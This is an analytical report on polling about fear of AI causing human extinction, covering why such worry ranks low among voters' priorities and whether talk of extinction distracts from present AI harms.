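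Pew's national figure does not show the dip that YouGov's does, but Pew asks only once a year, and YouGov's figure had already recovered by Pew's survey of June 2025. The comparison therefore cannot show whether general unease held steady while fear of extinction fell. YouGov's own question about society suggests that unease and fear of extinction moved together. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% to 47%, while concern about extinction rose from 36% to 43%.

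### The effect of the September 2026 warnings

Neither series can show how much the warnings of September 2026 changed opinion, because Pew's last survey and YouGov's 45% result both came before them. The national polls taken during the warnings used different questions, so comparing one of them with an older poll would mostly measure the difference in wording.

Nearly half of Americans were already concerned about extinction in April, and slightly more than half were uneasy about AI in general in June. The warnings could therefore only have added to existing worry.

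According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published that September, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives went from 45% to 44%. That is the largest political change in this evidence, but it spans three years, and some of it probably came before September. In March 2025 the parties were almost level, with 38% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans concerned. By early 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, the figures were 46% and 37%. Liberals and Democrats are not identical groups, and the 2026 question did not name AI, so this is only a hint that the divergence had begun before the warnings.

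Polls taken while a story is in the news may also catch a temporary peak in concern. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz quote James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, as saying, "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones." The decline in concern after 2023 fits that account, but the recovery in 2025 fits it poorly, since AI was far more familiar by then.

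To measure the effect, a pollster would need to ask the same question of the same kind of sample shortly before and shortly after. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Weighted Toplines* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey that repeated several questions from February and March. Another round of the survey would at least separate the change since summer from the change that was already under way.

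### Six Western countries

Public First put Politico's questions to more than 2,000 adults each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, over the same three days in September as the American poll that found 63%. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the results. The Romanian outlet Digi24 places the United States, France, Britain and Canada near the top of that range.

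Ten points is a narrow range for six countries with different politics and AI industries of very different sizes. The countries differed more in how many people gave the most extreme answer. On average, 12% thought humanity would "almost certainly" be destroyed, but 17% of Americans did, which implies an average of about 11% in the other five countries. Americans were also the least likely to dismiss the danger. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* reports that 22% of them thought the risk was very low (15%) or nonexistent (7%), compared with as many as 33% elsewhere.

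Support for a pause varied even less, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. These respondents agreed that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% to 40% wanted development to continue to gain large benefits. In Canada and Britain, 53% would accept falling behind other countries if that made AI safer. Respondents in all six countries also tended to think that AI company staff who warn of extinction are sincere rather than marketing their products.

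These national averages come from a single week when the warnings were international news, so some of the agreement may be due to people having read the same stories. All six countries are also wealthy Western democracies, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion in Asia, Africa or Latin America, where most people live and where the press may have covered the warnings differently or hardly at all.

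### Age, sex, education and use of AI

The age pattern has reversed. In April 2023, 60% of American adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Much of that difference had little to do with AI, because young adults were also about twice as likely to worry about humanity ending from any cause, and were more worried about asteroids and climate change. By March 2025 they were the least concerned age group, with 27% concerned in a YouGov poll, compared with 42% of people aged 30 to 44 and 35% of those 65 and over. The poll included only 280 people under 30, but a drop from 60% to 27% is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

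Meanwhile, young adults were becoming more worried about AI in daily life. Pew's figure for under-30s rose from 42% in 2023 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Jobs are one likely reason, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. Young adults' concern about extinction can apparently fall while their anxiety about finding work grows, so Pew's series is not a good substitute for YouGov's.

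Men and women are about equally concerned about extinction from AI. In March 2025, 36% of men and 37% of women were concerned. Women are more pessimistic about AI in other respects. In spring 2026, half of women expected AI to have negative effects on society, compared with 40% of men.

College graduates and people without a degree disagree mainly about AI's benefits. In the same survey, 42% of graduates expected AI to be good for society, compared with 25% of people without a degree. Graduates were also less likely to describe themselves as "scared" (18%, compared with 26%). Neither question mentioned extinction, but the answers suggest that graduates feel they have more to gain from AI.

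Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, predicts that using AI will reduce the fear of it. Digi24 quotes him objecting to the six-country poll on the grounds that people have heard frightening stories about AI but most have not felt its benefits. In every country polled except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. American evidence supports him on attitudes to AI in general. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, about twice the share among the public as a whole.

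Concern about extinction, however, has been higher among people more familiar with AI. In April 2023, 63% of frequent AI users were concerned about it, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. The two groups worried equally about nuclear weapons, so the gap wasn't just a matter of frequent users being more anxious in general. It may have reflected age, since frequent users may have been younger and young people were the most worried at the time. But in late 2024 concern was also higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, at 49% compared with 36% overall. People impressed by what AI can do have reason to expect both more good and more danger from it.

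These group differences explain little about how much any individual worries. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, surveyed Americans about 16 worries in October 2025, according to Travis M.'s technical report. Demographic traits accounted for only 8% of the variation in overall concern. Being a woman and being spiritual predicted slightly more worry, and political alignment had no significant effect.

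### Why the parties differ more over a pause than over the risk

Politico's American results showed more concern about AI on the left than on the right, although headlines stressed how closely the parties agreed. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which divides the answers by 2024 vote, reports that 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 26% of the left and 17% of the right saw a "significant risk". Interfax reports that 70% of Democratic-leaning respondents and 61% of Republican-leaning ones saw at least a moderate risk. Pausing development had the support of 58% of the left and 44% of the right.

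The gap was about 9 points on the risk and 14 on the pause, but with subgroups of this size, some of the difference between the two gaps could be chance. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* shows a clearer contrast. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited (50% and 51%), but they differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI.

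People can worry about extinction and still oppose a pause, because their view of a pause also depends on what they would give up for it and whom they trust to carry it out. Suppose two voters both think there is a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, but only one expects other countries to respect a pause. The other expects China to carry on, and can oppose a pause because of the risk, since pausing would leave the danger in place and put a rival in charge of it. Nearly half of Trump voters told Public First that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Trump voters were also more likely than Harris voters to see the warnings as marketing, which is a reason to doubt any policy that AI companies recommend.

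Leaders may also have widened the gap through elite cues, which are signals from trusted leaders or parties that members of the public use to form their own opinions. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, while President Trump called the warnings a hoax and said America should lead the race. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll of 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". That difference is consistent with voters following their leaders, but a CBS News poll of 16–18 September, also taken after Trump had dismissed the danger, found that views did not closely follow partisanship. The two polls asked different questions, and nobody tested whether respondents had heard what either politician said.

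### What AI researchers were asked

The 5% figure from surveys of AI researchers is an estimate of the chance of extinction, so it can't be compared with the 45% of Americans who are concerned about it. The two figures don't show that the people who know most are the least worried, since someone who puts the chance at 5% can also be concerned.

The 5% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Different groups answered different versions of the question, and the one with the 5% median covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it was broader than YouGov's. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome specifically through human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%.

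The second figure should be lower, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. The public made a similar mistake in April 2023, when 43% told YouGov they were concerned about the human race ending from any cause and 46% about AI ending it. Experts, like the public, evidently react to what a question makes them picture, so the exact figure of 5% should not be given much weight. A direct comparison between experts and the public requires asking both groups identical questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did this in 2023, and the voters gave higher ratings than the experts.

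In a University College London survey of AI researchers, only about 3% named existential risks without prompting. Critics of the extinction warnings can cite that figure to argue that the fear is a fringe view, while campaigners can cite the 5% median to argue that it is mainstream. Both figures can be accurate for the same people. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance that AI will spread misinformation will most likely answer "misinformation" when asked an open question about risks. People tend to answer such questions with what comes to mind first, which is often something likely, current or close to their own work.

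Each format can also mislead. A closed question brings up extinction itself, so researchers who have never thought about it still have to enter a number, and 5% is a convenient choice because it sounds neither dismissive nor alarmist. An open question misses people who take a risk seriously but don't list it, perhaps because they ran out of patience or thought it would look foolish. The closed format is therefore better for finding out whether researchers consider extinction possible, and the open one for finding out whether it dominates their thinking about AI. In 2023 the typical researcher would not rule extinction out, but judging by the 3%, very few thought of it first.

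## Why people who expect extinction still rank other issues higher

Most Americans who think AI will probably cause human extinction do not count AI among the issues that matter most to them. This is because a threat's salience, or how high a person ranks it among their most important problems, is separate from whether they think it is likely and whether it concerns them. A smoker can think that cigarettes will probably kill him, worry about it, and still name the rent as his biggest problem this month.

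Salience is also relative, like any ranking, so AI can slip down a voter's list just because petrol prices have gone up.

### The Argument's poll

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain, its director of political data, reports that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

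| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 93% of voters who expect extinction therefore put at least two other issues ahead of AI. Of the voters who listed AI, about two-thirds did not expect extinction and presumably had jobs or some other harm in mind.

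If expecting extinction and listing AI as a top issue were unrelated, about 1.6% of voters would have done both (6% of 27%). The actual share was about 2%, so expecting extinction seems to make very little difference to whether someone treats AI as a top issue. Rounding makes this less certain, because the true share could be between about 1% and 3%. At 3%, voters who expect extinction would be nearly three times as likely as other voters to list AI, and they would make up half of those who listed it. Even then, roughly nine in ten voters who expect extinction would have left AI out.

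The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", overstates the data. AI could have been the third priority of every voter who expects extinction. A voter may also name healthcare because Congress could act on it this year, without considering it more serious than human extinction.

### The AI harms that people name first

Anthropic (2026) paid YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms from AI personally concerned them and rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64%, becoming unable to think without AI 56%, and misinformation 52%. A rogue AI destroying civilisation, a harm close to extinction, came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

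Anthropic counted people as worried if they chose anything above the lowest point on a five-point scale, so the 27% includes mild worry. But people had to mark a harm before rating it, which may be one reason the figure is so far below the 45% in YouGov's spring 2026 poll. Anthropic sells AI and its staff warn of extinction, so it is hard to say which result would have served its interests.

People ranked the risks in much the same order after the warnings of September 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The share who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for many jobs disappearing, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for extinction, the lowest.

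In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to press for safer AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) used the results to identify the groups closest to taking civic action on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Asked about particular harms, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Seismic's paper cites the same survey, along with other polls, for a figure of around 60% concerned about loss of control. Loss of control, a much broader idea than extinction, apparently worries roughly as many people as job loss does.

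### The same gap for climate change

Climate change has been a political issue for far longer than AI, and people who take it seriously also rank other things higher. The Western Journal's *CNN Data Analyst Admits People Simply 'Don't Care' About Left-Wing Climate Alarmism* (2026), from a conservative outlet, reports figures that CNN analyst Harry Enten presented in August 2026. Some 39% of Americans called climate change a very big problem, almost the same share as in 2016, but only 3% named it as a top issue for the midterm elections. Even if everyone in the 3% was also in the 39%, about 92% of the people who called it a very big problem put something else first. This is close to The Argument's 93%, though partly by luck, since the questions were different.

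Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) offers a fairer comparison because it put AI and climate on the same list. Asked for the two biggest issues facing the country, 4% of voters chose AI, 6% chose the environment and climate change, and 46% chose the cost of living.

A good explanation of AI's low salience should therefore also work for climate change, and competition from other issues does. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, said there is only "a certain amount of oxygen" for the top issues (quoted in TechYes, 2026). In 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and petrol cost about a third more than a year earlier. If competition is the main cause, AI should climb the rankings in a quieter year. Competition means that most issues must rank low, but it doesn't explain why someone who expects extinction from AI would rank AI among them.

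### Avoiding thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues think people rank other issues higher partly because they avoid reminders of death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders cause anxiety and that people defend themselves by playing down or rejecting the message. The research they cite for this concerns matters such as cancer care and advertising. They are campaigners explaining why extinction warnings have not mobilised the public. Their own test of campaign messages measured which ones people found compelling, but not why.

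If avoidance of death were the main cause, people would rank extinction low but AI's other harms normally. Yet just 6% of voters in The Argument's poll listed AI for any reason, including jobs. The theory also doesn't easily explain the 27% who said extinction was likely, although they may have put the thought out of their minds afterwards.

The theory that reminders of death make people turn away does not easily explain the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack. A film about nuclear war is as strong a reminder of death as any warning about AI, yet Trippenbach and colleagues credit this one with changing public opinion and policy. They attribute its success to the fact that many people then remembered the Second World War and everyone knew the pictures of Hiroshima. That may be why nuclear war felt real to the audience.

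### Lack of personal experience

People engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Jain similarly argues that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see AI's impact themselves. If this is right, AI will rank low among people whose lives it has not changed, and will rise as its effects reach them.

Several polls fit the first half of that prediction. In April 2026, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* found that 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the United States, but only 30% thought it hurt their own lives, and 43% said it made no difference to them. In the October poll by ABC and its partners, 57% called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers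 worried that technology would make their own job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier but far below the share who expect AI to destroy jobs in general.

The national debt also ranks low among voters' concerns. In the 2026 financial year the US government spent more on interest than on defence, yet only 13% of voters put debt and government spending among their top three issues, compared with 46% for inflation (Rowland, 2026, *Poll: Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns*). Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that everyone feels prices, whereas debt is abstract and people do not think about it in their daily lives.

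However, some abstract issues rank very high. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 73% of voters considered the future of democracy very important to their vote, second only to the economy. Few of them can have felt this issue as directly as they feel the price of groceries. They may feel that they are watching it unfold in the news, which would mean that a steady supply of vivid events can substitute for personal experience.

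Using AI is also different from being harmed by it. Anthropic found that people who used AI at work every day were less worried about job loss than people who did not use it at all (54% against 70%), so familiarity by itself may not make AI a more important issue to people.

Jain compares AI to abortion. Voters disliked the idea of overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Voters could not learn from experiencing extinction in the same way, because nobody would survive it. If lack of experience is the main obstacle, only a smaller disaster could remove it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, asked what would change AI's salience and worried that the answer "is a crisis".

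### Powerlessness

People may see little point in prioritizing a danger they feel unable to affect. If so, among people equally worried about extinction, those who think public pressure can change something would rank AI higher, but none of the polls discussed here allows that comparison. Seismic's respondents did describe AI as something that happens to them, but voters also have little control over inflation or the war in Iran, and they rank both high. Among Echelon's voters, 29% named political corruption as one of their two biggest issues, and complaining of corruption doesn't suggest confidence in one's own influence.

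A narrower version is more believable, that voters care about AI but see no way to vote on it. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked people which party they agreed with on 12 policy areas. On AI, 51% agreed with neither, the highest share for any area, followed by 33% on the budget deficit. Causation could also run the other way, since parties have little reason to take a clear position on an issue few voters rank highly.

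### Discounting the future

People tend to give less weight to harms further in the future, and many people who expect extinction think it is distant. In the Rethink Priorities survey, more than twice as many adults thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years as within 10. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people underestimate exponential growth, so if AI starts to speed up its own development, the danger would be closer than it looks.

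Ordinary discounting is too weak to explain the whole gap. A person who discounts the future by 5% a year gives a death 50 years from now about 9% of the weight of a death today. Even at 9% of its weight, the death of everyone is far worse than expensive petrol. People who expect extinction would have to discount much more steeply, or take a question about the country's biggest issues to be about the present.

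Some evidence suggests that they read it that way. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a Public First survey that asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about the next five years. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration and energy security. The countries and the lists differ from those in the American polls, and "AI development" covers much more than extinction. But a third is so much higher than the 4% or 6% in those polls that the change of time frame probably explains some of the difference. If so, many people believe AI will matter a great deal, but few think it is the most important issue now.

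### Answers that cost nothing

Some people may tell a pollster that AI will probably wipe out humanity just to show that they dislike AI, since saying so commits them to nothing. Their answers would then have little connection with anything else they say or do, which fits The Argument's figures if the overlap really is about 2%. People who dislike AI in general should also be more likely to say they fear extinction. In the ABC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call AI bad for society (63% against 47%) and to see a high risk of extinction (40% against 24%).

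But people who were only venting would presumably call every risk high. In that poll, a majority thought AI was bad for society, but only a third saw a high risk of extinction. Many people who dislike AI therefore don't rate the extinction risk as high, so at least some respondents are answering the question the pollster asked.

The best test would be whether people give money or time, such as a donation or an evening at a meeting. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that about 300 people came to a London march in February 2026, which PauseAI helped organise and described as the largest protest ever held about AI safety. The low turnout fits the idea that people answer surveys without much conviction, but it fits just as well with people feeling powerless, and most people never march about anything.

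Lack of experience and a focus on present problems are the best-supported explanations, and avoidance of thoughts about death is the least supported. None of these polls asked people who expect extinction why they had left AI off their list, which would have been a simple way to start telling the explanations apart.

### Salience in the November 2026 elections

Before the September warnings, hardly any American voters ranked AI first. In May, Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) found that 1% of likely voters in closely fought congressional districts wanted Congress to make it the top priority. In July, Daniller and colleagues asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Twenty-nine percent named economic issues, while fewer than 4% named AI, too few for it to appear in the published results.

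After the warnings, Pew found in October that 44% of voters called AI very important to their vote. On election day, over half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

| Poll | Date (2026) | What voters were choosing | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | 5–14 May | Top priority for Congress | 1% |
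| Jain | 29 May–3 June | Two top issues | 6% |
| Echelon Insights | June | Biggest issue; two biggest issues | 1%; 4% |
| Daniller and colleagues | 6–12 July | One issue for candidates to discuss, in their own words | Below 4% |
| Pew Research Center | Published 8 October | Whether each of 16 issues is very important to their vote | 44%, 11th of 16 |
| CBS News | November | Whether AI data centres are a major factor | Over half |

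The jump from single figures to 44% comes mostly from how the questions were asked. The earlier polls made voters choose between issues, whereas Pew let them rate all 16 as very important. In Pew's poll, 84% gave the economy that rating, and AI came 11th, just ahead of the size of government and climate policy. The exit poll has the same weakness, since CBS News (2026) reports that roughly nine in ten voters also called government corruption a major factor. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

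No pollster in the table asked the same question before and after September, so a rise from 1% to 3% or 4% could have gone unnoticed. Any rise may also have begun before September. In April, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a poll described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, but it was gaining importance faster than any other issue. The warnings clearly did not make AI one of the leading issues of the election.

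Data centres were the part of AI that did matter in some campaigns. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made them a central issue. In a New York Times and Siena poll from early September, 61% of likely voters opposed building more data centres. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that the most common worry was water use or the environment (32%), followed by the effect on local communities (21%). Another 18% expressed a general distrust or dislike of AI, which could include some fear of extinction. Still, most voters in the poll did not consider data centres a priority.

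## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk reduces attention to near-term harms. If it is true, warning of extinction does damage whether or not the danger is real. "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", an editorial in *Nature*, made the claim in June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*, in "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". They listed wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care, and urged regulators not to fall for what they saw as a manoeuvre by AI companies.

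The argument has five steps:

1. Attention, money and political time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses some of them.
3. What it uses would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. AI companies benefit, because discussing a hypothetical catastrophe is cheaper than repairing the damage they already do.
5. The talk therefore leaves present harms worse than they would have been.

Critics rarely spell out all five. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any academic work that set out the argument, so in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* they reconstructed a version of it from articles and interviews. They concluded that it was largely unsupported. One of the seven researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they have a stake in the question.

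### What extinction talk displaces

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, defended the first step in a 2023 essay for Undark. He granted that people could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but argued that "money and attention are finite" in practice. He thought the Center for AI Safety had conceded this by calling extinction a "priority". The limit on attention is hard to dispute, since a committee can't spend the same afternoon on both superintelligence and biased hiring software.

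A committee that spends an afternoon on extinction might otherwise have spent it on farm subsidies rather than hiring software. The total attention that AI gets isn't fixed either. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. When the total is growing this fast, a bill about catastrophe need not replace one about deepfakes.

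Hanna and Bender argue that talk of extinction leads more directly to neglect of present harms. They think corporate research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also point to the voluntary promises AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. They consider those promises toothless and say the companies hinted at an apocalypse instead of addressing real problems.

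The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, which appeared after the warnings of September 2026, applies the argument to war. It warns that people who picture machines escaping human control will overlook machines that are under human control. Its example is Lavender, a system that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. This version of the argument is stronger in that it doesn't depend on anybody's motives, but it still needs evidence that Lavender would have received more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

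### How likely a catastrophe must be to deserve attention

Many critics also think extinction is too improbable to deserve much attention. Calo called the risk low, and *Nature*'s editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks". The philosopher Huw Price replied to the editorial, arguing in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

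One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals failing in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests borrowing a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from commercial aviation, in which about one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. Anyone who wants to set extinction aside would therefore have to be almost certain that it won't happen, and he doubts that *Nature* had assembled the expertise to be that certain.

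One objection is that this principle could forbid almost anything, since somebody can always claim that a new technology has a tiny chance of ending the world. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price thinks the objection is reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

Price's argument works against people who say that nobody should discuss extinction, but it doesn't establish how much of a limited budget extinction should get. Much of the disagreement about distraction is about how likely extinction is. At odds of one in 10 million, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is 800, fewer than many present problems cause. At the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023, it is 400 million. Counting future generations would raise both numbers enormously. Someone who believes the lower odds could agree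 with Price that the risk needs watching and still want nearly all the money to go to present harms.

### Whether AI companies benefit

Calo gave two reasons to think that AI companies gain from talk of extinction. Warning about a distant threat costs them less than fixing biased models or using less energy, and a product that could end the world sounds too powerful for any business to do without. Bender told the BBC much the same in 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies direct people's attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

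Swoboda and colleagues reply that companies usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco firms did, because frightened voters demand regulation. They also doubt that extinction talk caused the boom in AI investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that. The warnings also seem to make poor advertising. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the obvious response from Americans who hear that AI could become vastly more powerful is to ask why the companies are racing to build it.

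Critics disagree about how the companies might benefit from talk of extinction. *Nature*'s editors thought that talk of all-powerful machines weakened the case for regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, thinks Anthropic uses fear to obtain regulation that would protect it from smaller competitors. Both could be partly right if companies want light rules that they have helped to write.

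Calo predicted that action against extinction would amount to vague papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. That proved too pessimistic. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes an Illinois law on catastrophic risks that requires outside audits of the most advanced models from 2028. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed this one. It may have come to accept regulation, or it may have preferred this law to a stricter one.

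Even if the companies benefit, it doesn't follow that present harms have lost attention. To find out, we need to know what people and institutions did after hearing the warnings.

### Experiments on 10,800 readers

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis on individual readers in three online experiments in 2024. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Each study had different participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

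In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ only in topic.

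Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, present harms and benefits. The capability question asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. The likelihood question asked whether each outcome would occur within ten years, and the impact question asked how significant it would be if it did. Study 1 included only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in Study 2 and used all three questions in Study 3.

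The table shows the effects of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value in brackets is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
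| The same, 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms, 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't make people think it less capable of present harms, and in Study 1 they made people think it more capable of them. In Study 3, people thought AI much more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms much more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

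The result that best fits the distraction hypothesis comes from Study 2, where the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points. One might expect this effect, because a biased loan decision can seem trivial to someone who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity. The adjusted p-value only just misses the conventional threshold, so it alone does not justify dismissing the result.

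Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, and it was the better test. It was larger, and participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random from each category. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points around Study 3's estimate, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The preregistrations contained 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, a few results will look like real effects by chance. But Study 3 had no British participants, so the headlines could still have affected Britons differently.

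The impact question is also hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and benefits. This is strange if they took the question literally, and it differs from what Gruetzemacher and colleagues found. Perhaps some of Hoes and Gilardi's participants gave low ratings to outcomes they didn't believe in.

The experiment's three questions did not cover what people would work on, donate to or want Congress to deal with first. A participant could think bias just as likely and harmful as before, yet spend their time reading about superintelligence instead. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes qualified her claim, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

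As far as anyone can tell, the experiments changed few people's minds about this debate. When the results came out, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of AI hype, said he had been wrong to worry that talk of extinction would distract from present harms, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the worry had proved mistaken for public policy as well as for individual opinion.

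Reading five headlines once is very different from months of news coverage. The closest thing to a test of prolonged coverage came in autumn 2026, when extinction was in the news for weeks. Present harms still ranked well above extinction in the ABC poll that October, but there was no matching poll from August, so we can't tell whether their lead had shrunk.

The experiments also don't show whether talk of extinction distracts institutions. An editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants gave up nothing by reading about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes this point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans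 for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

### Legislators' time

Talk of extinction does not appear to have taken over the agenda of American state legislatures. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) sorts 210 bills affecting industry by subject. Bills on frontier or foundation models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, made up 2.9%, and bills on "AI safety" 5.4%. Together they came to about 8%, and some of them may not have been about catastrophe. Automated decisions and other high-risk uses accounted for 11.7%, generative AI for 10.9%, employment for 9.6% and health for 8.8%.

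Introducing a bill is easy, and only 144 of the 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025 became law, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. But the laws passed in 2026 show a similar pattern. Engine, which lobbies for startups, counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law. Illinois was only the third state, after California and New York, to pass a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

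Those laws aren't mainly about extinction either. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes thresholds such as more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, and a disaster could cross either one without coming close to ending humanity.

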